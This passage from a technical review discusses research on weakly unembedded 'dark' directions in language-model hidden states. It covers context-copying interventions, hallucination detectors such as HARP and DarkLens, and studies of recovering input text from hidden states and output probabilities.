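| Qwen, recall | 0.95–1.00 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Llama, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
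| Llama, recall | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |

In Qwen, shuffling the dark components sharply reduced the use of the passage but barely affected recall. The control reduced recall more, bringing it close to guessing at layers 16 to 19, so recall still depended on these layers but not on their dark components. In Llama, the drop on NQ-Swap was clear, but the drop on ConflictQA at layers 20 to 23 was only about 16 of the 400 examples.

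In Llama's early layers, the control reduced the preference for the passage's answer on NQ-Swap even more than the dark shuffle did. It also reduced this preference in Qwen's early and middle layers. Kuleshova and colleagues point out that shuffling disrupts information about position, whichever directions it affects, so these results are only weak evidence about the dark subspace in particular.

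The recall questions are also an imperfect comparison because they are much shorter than the passages. Shuffling a one-sentence question mixes components from a few related words, while shuffling a passage can give a word the component of a word in an unrelated sentence. Placing an irrelevant passage before each recall question would make the two tasks more alike.

The effect in Qwen comes from many directions. At layers 20 to 23, shuffling only the weakest 32 directions lowered the NQ-Swap score from 0.88 to 0.76. With 64 directions it fell to 0.63, with 128 to 0.37 and with all 205 to 0.22. Xu found only two near-zero singular values in the dark subspace of Qwen3-8B, so most of the effect seems to come from directions to which W_U gives small but not negligible weight.

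Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a plausible wrong answer that appeared neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. Shuffling the dark components made this answer and the remembered one more likely by almost the same amount. Without the dark subspace, the model uses the passage less and favors generally plausible answers, whether or not it remembers them. The subspace therefore doesn't seem to act as a switch between passage and memory.

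### Strengthening and weakening the dark component

If the dark component helps a model use its context, strengthening it might increase that use. At each layer from 20 to 23, Kuleshova and colleagues multiplied the dark component by 1 + α and the rest of the state by 1 − α, then rescaled the state to its original length. With α = 0.2, each change makes the dark component 1.5 times as long relative to the rest. Over the four layers, this factor would compound to about five if the layers added nothing in between.

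Strengthening the dark component made both models prefer the passage's answer more often, and weakening it did the opposite. In Qwen the gain lasted across the strengths tested, but in Llama it peaked around α = 0.2 and then declined. The increase is useful evidence because general damage to the models would be unlikely to make them use the passage more.

The same change to a middle band had almost no effect in Qwen. But this band had only 205 directions, and if it holds little of the state's length, restoring the length almost cancels the reduction in the rest of the state. Strengthening a long dark component, however, does weaken the rest, which could include a remembered answer that earlier MLPs wrote in directions that W_U maps strongly to the logits. The gain could therefore come partly from weakening that answer rather than strengthening the signal from the passage.

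In Llama, where the middle band had 883 directions, strengthening the band made the model use the passage less, and weakening it made the model use the passage more. This fits the researchers' account, since strengthening the middle band also weakens the dark component relative to the whole state.

### A direct effect on the output

Kuleshova and colleagues assume that dark components have a negligible effect on the logits. Xu's results for the final state of both models' base versions contradict this. A component swapped at layer 20 could therefore persist to W_U and change the prediction without any attention head reading it.

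A direct effect probably doesn't explain everything, because it should also have harmed predictions on ordinary text, where the loss rose only modestly. Exchanges as early as layers 4 to 7 were also enough to stop Qwen from copying. But the experiments can't rule out that a direct effect contributed, because they changed the states at the positions where the model predicts as well as the states it copies from. Exchanging components only in the first copy of a random sequence, or only within a passage, would settle this, because those states can influence the later answer only through attention.

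### Unnatural states and the weaker effect in Llama

As with Xu's replacements, the exchanged parts may not fit together. A head that reads a dark component from "cloud" and the rest of the state from "river" might fail because the two conflict, even if it could have copied the token from the visible part alone. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that interventions often push states outside their natural range. These shifts can be harmless, but they can also activate pathways the network does not normally use.

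*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way that changing a subspace can mislead researchers. The subspace may combine a direction that varies with a feature but has no effect with another that could affect the output but normally stays almost constant. Changing the subspace then moves the second direction to an unusual value, which changes the output and makes it look as if the subspace normally carries the feature. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common this is.

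The control partly addresses these objections, because exchanging a middle band creates the same kind of mismatch, often in many more directions, and Qwen could still copy. But Kuleshova and colleagues matched the two exchanges by general damage, not by the length of the vector they replaced. Xu found that the weakest 5% of directions hold 69% of the squared length of the normalized final state in Qwen3-8B, but only 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. If earlier layers differ similarly, the dark exchange replaced a much larger part of the state in Qwen, which could explain why Llama was less affected. A control of equal length, like the one Xu used at the final layer, would test this.

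The evidence so far comes from one recent preprint and two models of similar size. Repeating the exchange in LLaMA 2 would show whether the difference from Cancedda's conclusion is due to the models or the tasks.

### Weakly read directions in other models

Other research supports parts of the idea that attention moves information through directions that barely affect the output of W_U. *Talking Heads* (2024) finds that a head in layer 6 of Pythia-160M influences a head in layer 9 mainly through a single component of its weights. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes copying as a series of steps that each use a separate subspace. Such narrow channels could lie in the dark subspace or equally well outside it.

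Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, studied small 12-layer models of the GPT-2 type. Applying the logit lens to the attention layers' outputs gave logits at an angle of 75 to 96 degrees to the model's final logits. Rotating the attention heads' value vectors by 10 degrees towards the output direction raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The two rotations did about equal damage when each position kept its own rotated value instead of mixing values from several positions.

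Oskin concludes that attention keeps its values away from the output direction because averaging predictions from different positions would blur them. The rotation experiment is good evidence that this separation matters in these small models, but it doesn't show that the values lie in the dark subspace. A vector can be at right angles to the final prediction and still strongly raise the logits of other tokens.

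The current token's identity may also be hard to read out through W_U. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a token's two vectors are largely at right angles. An early hidden state can therefore identify its own token without raising that token's logit much. But most directions at right angles to a token's unembedding vector lie outside the weakest 5%.

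*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examines models that work on arithmetic problems while processing meaningless filler tokens. The logit lens reveals intermediate values of the calculation in the states at those tokens, so models don't store all their working information in dark directions.

### Identifying what the dark components encode

Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that information in dark directions may influence where attention heads look, but they don't identify the mechanism. Their exchange between random sequences narrows down what that information could be. Because the donor state comes from the same position in a sequence that starts repeating at the same point, the exchange preserves anything that depends only on position or on whether the text is repeating. If copying fails because information is lost, that information must concern particular tokens. It could be the identity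 of the current token, the record of the previous one, or the copied token being passed to the output.

The model's wrong predictions could help distinguish these possibilities. If a sequence receives all its dark components from one donor, those components still match across the two copies, so a head that relied only on them would find the right position. If the head also copied the token's identity from the dark component, the model would predict the donor's next token. Kuleshova and colleagues report how much copying deteriorated, but not which tokens the model predicted instead.

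A more precise experiment would use donors that differ in only one respect. In a text containing "lamp river", one could replace the dark component at "river" with that of another "river" at the same position but after "stone". If the component records the previous token, the model should now continue a later "stone" with "river", even though "stone" had not occurred before. To test whether the component carries the identity of the token to be copied, one could use a "cloud" that follows "lamp" as the donor. If it does, the model should continue a later "lamp" with "cloud".

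Changing only the earlier occurrence would rule out a direct effect on the output. Researchers could find out which head reads the signal, and how, by changing only the copy of the state from which one head computes its keys or its values. A specific, predicted error would be much stronger evidence than a failure to copy, because general damage is unlikely to produce that error.

Another approach starts from subspaces that researchers have already interpreted. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides hidden states into subspaces whose contents are not specified in advance. In one late layer, it identifies a subspace for position, several for local context and one for the output of induction. Measuring how much such subspaces overlap with the dark subspace in Qwen3-8B would suggest which donors to try first.

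## Reading the hidden signal from outside: error detection and input recovery

An observer can read a model's hidden states without changing them. Some researchers have built detectors that use the dark subspace to spot false or unsupported answers. Others have studied how much of the input text one can recover from hidden states or exact output probabilities. Success in either case shows that the information is present but, as with any probe, doesn't show that the model uses it.

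### A detector trained on the weakest directions

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating something false as if it were fact. To detect this, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, use the singular values of W_U to divide the final hidden state into two parts. They call the strongest 95% of directions the semantic subspace, because these largely determine the next token. They call the rest the reasoning subspace, on the theory that it holds intermediate results that W_U filters out. Their derivation assumes that the singular values in the reasoning subspace are exactly zero, and in practice they treat its effect on the logits as negligible.

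The detector is a two-layer neural network that receives only the state's coordinates in the reasoning subspace. It gives each token of an answer a score between 0 and 1, and the answer's overall score is the highest of these. In one example, a model names Shanghai as the capital of the United States. The token "Shanghai" scores 0.73, while every token of the correct answer scores below 0.01.

For training, Hu and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and labelled them by comparing each with a reference answer. They tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of questions. It worked best with 256 directions, about 6 or 7% of each model's width.

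The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%. "Best other" is the highest result among six existing methods.

| Questions | Qwen, HARP | Qwen, best other | Llama, HARP | Llama, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 84.0 | 78.9 | 89.4 | 62.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 88.1 | 64.4 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| TriviaQA | 92.8 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 76.3 |
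| TyDiQA | 88.4 | 74.8 | 86.6 | 82.4 |

HARP had the highest score in all eight comparisons, but it was the only method trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Of the other methods, some measure the model's confidence, some compare several answers to the same question, and one learns from unlabelled answers. Part of HARP's lead may therefore come from the labels rather than the subspace.

A better test of the subspace gives the same detector an equal number of other features. On NQ Open and TruthfulQA, the detector scored 84 to 89% with the weakest singular directions, 63 to 74% with features of the unprojected hidden state, and 60 to 76% with randomly chosen singular directions. A small network can therefore predict correctness more easily from the weakest directions than from the same number of other features. But in Llama 3.1 8B, an unusually large part of the final state's length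 lies in the weakest directions, so random directions would usually give the detector a much smaller part of the state. Hu and colleagues also don't report a detector trained on the whole state, which contains the same information and might do just as well.

The choice of test questions also affects what the scores mean. Hu and colleagues trained on 75% of the questions the model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. They tested on the remaining 25%, plus all the questions it had never answered correctly. Nearly all correct answers in the test therefore come from questions the model can answer, while many wrong ones come from questions it can't. A detector could score well by recognizing unfamiliar questions, even if it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

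The detector carried over from one dataset of short factual questions to another. When Hu and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA, it was almost as accurate on NQ Open as a detector trained on NQ Open.

### Whether the subspace holds reasoning

Hu and colleagues justify the division partly by showing that the model's chosen tokens stayed near the top of its ranking when they removed the reasoning subspace from the final state. But they did not compare this with removing components of equal length in other directions.

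Xu made that comparison with HARP's own directions in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing them left the model's original top token in first place in 47% of web documents, compared with 68% for random removals of the same length. The prediction change K was 4.3 times as large as for the random removals, so W_U doesn't filter this subspace out.

The two findings may both be correct, because they concern different texts. When a model answers a factual question, one continuation is often much more likely than the others, and it can remain the most likely even after a large change to the logits. In ordinary web text, several continuations may be almost equally likely, so a smaller change could alter which one ranks first.

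In Xu's tests of two Qwen3 base models, whether removing HARP's subspace did more harm than random removals depends on the measure. The original top token stayed first in 15 to 16% of documents after Xu removed HARP's subspace, and in only 5 to 13% after random removals. But the token's median rank fell much further when Xu removed HARP's subspace, to 3,434 in the 1.7B model and 37,732 in the 8B model, compared with 57 and 1,110 for random removals. K was also 2.0 and 1.3 times as large as for random removals. The subspace holds about half or more of these states' squared length, so every removal in this test was drastic.

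Hu and colleagues also found that the main direction of Qwen-2.5-7B's hidden states lies mostly in the semantic subspace in the first three layers and more in the reasoning subspace in the last three. They calculated this direction without subtracting the average state, so it may largely reflect a vector that all the states share, which would not contain reasoning about a particular question.

In one demonstration, they asked a model for the capital of a fictional place called Epsilon, and it made up an answer. When they removed between 8 and 64 of the weakest directions at layer 22 or 23, the model mostly replied that it lacked the information. The demonstration used a single prompt and didn't test removing random directions for comparison. If the subspace held the model's reasoning, one would also expect removing it to make the answer worse.

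The name "reasoning subspace" is not justified, because the four datasets mostly test factual recall and reading comprehension, and a detector could predict errors on them from a signal of uncertainty or unfamiliarity. The experiments support the more modest claim that the weakest directions contain information about whether an answer is correct.

### The share of the state in the dark subspace

Kuleshova and colleagues built a detector for a different kind of error, statements that the source text given to the model does not support. In their interventions, strengthening the dark component had made two models follow a passage more often. They therefore use the size of this component as a measure of how much a model relies on its context. Their Dark Matter Ratio is the dark component's length divided by the length of the whole hidden state:

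$$\mathrm{DMR}(h) = \frac{\|P_{\mathrm{dark}}\,h\|}{\|h\|},$$

where $P_{\mathrm{dark}}$ keeps only the part of the state in the dark subspace. If this subspace contains 5% of the directions, a random vector has a ratio of about √0.05, or 0.22. Doubling the state's length does not change the ratio.

The detector, DarkLens, combines this ratio with a score for reliance on memory from an earlier detector called ReDeEP. The memory score applies the logit lens before and after an MLP and measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. A large difference counts as a sign that the model is drawing on knowledge stored in its weights. For each token t, DarkLens calculates

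$$H(t) = \sum_{\ell}\mathrm{PKS}_\ell(t) - \beta\,\mathrm{DMR}(t),$$

where PKS is the memory score, the sum runs over selected layers, and β sets the weight of the Dark Matter Ratio, which comes from one chosen layer. A high average over the response suggests that the source text does not support it. The method needs only one pass through the model, whereas some rivals generate several responses or run the model again with a different document.

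Kuleshova and colleagues tested DarkLens on long answers to questions (MS MARCO), news summaries (CNN/DM) and one-sentence summaries (XSum). MS MARCO and CNN/DM had human annotations for only three of the six models. Each cell gives the AUROC of DarkLens, then that of the best of twelve other methods. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.69 |
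| Llama-2-7B | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | – | – | 0.71 / 0.62 |

DarkLens came first in eight of the twelve cases, tied in two, and lost the other two to a simpler measure based on the entropy of the model's predictions. Six of the eight leads were only 0.01 or 0.02, no larger than the variation between test splits. On the news summaries, no method did much better than guessing.

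DarkLens needs labelled examples, although it doesn't train a separate network. Kuleshova and colleagues used these examples to choose the layer, the number of dark directions, β and the number of layers in the memory score. Many of the simpler methods had no such tuning, but ReDeEP did. ReDeEP also uses the same memory score, but it measures reliance on context through attention weights. DarkLens scored higher than ReDeEP in eleven of the twelve cases. This is better evidence that the Dark Matter Ratio is useful than DarkLens's narrow leads over the best other method in each case.

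The ratio usually contributed most to the combined score. On MS MARCO with Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.72 alone, compared with 0.63 for the memory score and 0.71 for the two together. On XSum with Llama-3.1-8B, however, the ratio scored only 0.61, while the memory score alone and the combination both scored 0.65. This fits the finding that the dark subspace affects copying less in that model.

The choice of directions matters too. When Kuleshova and colleagues replaced the 64 weakest directions in Llama-2-7B, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.50 with 64 directions from the middle of the spectrum and to 0.52 with 64 random ones. The ratio worked better in later layers than in early ones, up to about 80% of the model's depth, but did worse near the final layer.

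The ratio can be low because the model has stopped using the context or because the rest of the state has grown, for example when MLPs add a remembered answer to it. In the second case, the ratio might partly measure reliance on memory, which would help explain why adding the memory score often makes little difference. Measuring each component's length separately would help distinguish these explanations.

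### Hidden states that identify the input

A hidden state also contains information about the text that produced it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that different prompts almost always give different hidden states at their last token.

For any two prompts, the squared distance between these states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights miss it with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. They also show that a finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps can't move randomly initialized weights into the thin set.

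The theorem requires smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. It fails, for example, if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding. It also does not cover models with rounded weights.

To see whether the result holds in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models. No two states were the same. The smallest distance between two states in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states in GPT-2 Small and in a Gemma model, and added every possible next token to each. More than 343 billion comparisons per model produced no match. Models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits also produced no match.

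However, we can infer little from this finding about which directions matter. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and projecting a finite set of distinct points onto a single random direction keeps them distinct with probability one. With unlimited precision, one number could therefore identify the prompt.

Recovering the text is also harder than showing that it is unique. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 prompts they tried from GPT-2 Small exactly, using the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. They did not recover a whole prompt from the state at the last position alone, and they left an efficient method for that to future work.

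### Directions for prediction and directions for identification

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, asks whether the directions that affect a model's prediction are the same as those that distinguish one input from another. If they were separate, blurring the directions that distinguish inputs before storing hidden states could protect users' text without harming the predictions.

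Bell examined the last token's state halfway through ten models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters. To find the directions that matter most for prediction, Bell calculated the gradient of the loss for many texts and took the 128 directions in which these gradients were strongest. Unlike a ranking by singular value, this method also accounts for the later layers.

In Mistral-7B and two 14-billion-parameter models, removing these 128 sensitive directions changed the predictions by only 0.06 to 0.20 nats. Keeping them and removing everything else changed the predictions by 5 to 10 nats. The sensitive directions may still be important, because the first test removed only 128 directions and the second removed thousands. Also, the gradient measures the effect of a small step along a direction, whereas removing the direction deletes the state's component along it, which may be small.

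The estimate for these larger models is shaky too. Bell used only 200 texts, and 200 gradients can span at most 200 directions, so the strongest 128 unsurprisingly accounted for over 99% of the gradients' squared length. Bell also reports that the chosen directions changed substantially between halves of the sample. In the GPT-2 models, where Bell used 2,000 texts, the result was reversed, and removing the 128 directions did about twice as much damage as keeping only those directions.

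If the differences between hidden states had no preferred direction, 128 out of d directions would preserve about √(128/d) of the typical distance between inputs, or 18% at a width of 4,096. Across the ten models, the fraction preserved by the sensitive directions closely followed this formula, so these directions seem to identify the input about as well as any other 128. The differences do have preferred directions, however, so Bell treats the formula as an empirical pattern, not a consequence of theory.

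Adding noise to the states showed how widely the identifying information is spread. In Mistral-7B, Bell added strong noise to 128 directions chosen to confuse an observer who matches states by ordinary distance. That observer found the right prompt among 500 only 7% of the time, compared with 93 to 95% for other kinds of noise that did equal damage to the predictions. But an observer who knew which directions were noisy could ignore them, and found the right prompt every time. The noise also changed the predictions by about 7 nats, so the states were no longer much use to the model.

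Bell tried 1,536 noise patterns, and none gave both moderate privacy and moderately accurate predictions. Still, the directions that most affect the output are not identical to those along which inputs differ most. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns match, five pretrained models scored between 1.7 and 9.3. Bell then trained a 90-million-parameter model that computes its output from only a small part of the hidden state and keeps the rest as memory. It scored 20 to 33, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for an ordinary model with the same training budget, but it predicted text less well. Training can therefore separate output from memory much more sharply than it usually does.

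### From probabilities back to the final state

Someone who sees only the output can often recover the normalized final state as well. If u is that state and $w_t$ is the row of W_U for token t, the difference between two log-probabilities is

$$\ln p_t - \ln p_r = (w_t - w_r)\cdot u,$$

apart from a constant that does not depend on the input. The softmax's denominator cancels, which leaves a linear equation in u. With one reference token r and d others, there are d equations for the d unknown coordinates. If the equations are independent, they determine u exactly for anyone who knows W_U. Without W_U, they still determine u up to an unknown linear map, which preserves all the information.

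In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this fact to compress a model's output from one number per vocabulary token to roughly one per dimension of the hidden state. Some tokens' vectors are almost linearly dependent, which makes some of the equations nearly redundant, so they chose all the tokens at random, including 100 extra. They then trained a separate model to guess hidden prompts from these compressed outputs. Given the output at a single position, it recovered 27.0% of the prompts to Llama 2 7B exactly, compared with 26.6% for an earlier method that used the whole output. Compression therefore seems to have lost little of practical value.

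A small singular value makes recovery less precise. After centring W_U and the log-probabilities ℓ over the vocabulary, the state's coordinate along the singular direction $v_i$ is

$$v_i \cdot u = \frac{a_i \cdot \ell}{\sigma_i}.$$

Any error in the log-probabilities is therefore divided by $\sigma_i$ too. Suppose each log-probability has an independent error of about 0.001. Because $a_i$ has length one, the error in $a_i \cdot \ell$ is also about 0.001. The error in the coordinate is then about 0.001 if the singular value is 1, 0.1 if it is 0.01, and 10 if it is 0.0001. A typical coordinate of a normalized state is about 1 in size, so the signal would still be readable at a singular value of 0.01 but not at 0.0001.

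In the models that Xu studied, errors in the dark subspace would typically be about 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as in an average direction, so an outsider could read most of that subspace almost as accurately as other directions. Reading GPT-2's near-zero directions would require much greater precision. In either case, the log-probabilities must be accurate even for very unlikely tokens, and keeping only a few decimal places of the probabilities would round most of them to zero.

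These equations can't recover the hidden state's length before the final normalization. However, someone who has the weights and can identify the prompt can rerun the model and measure the length directly. This would work even if no part of the model used the length.
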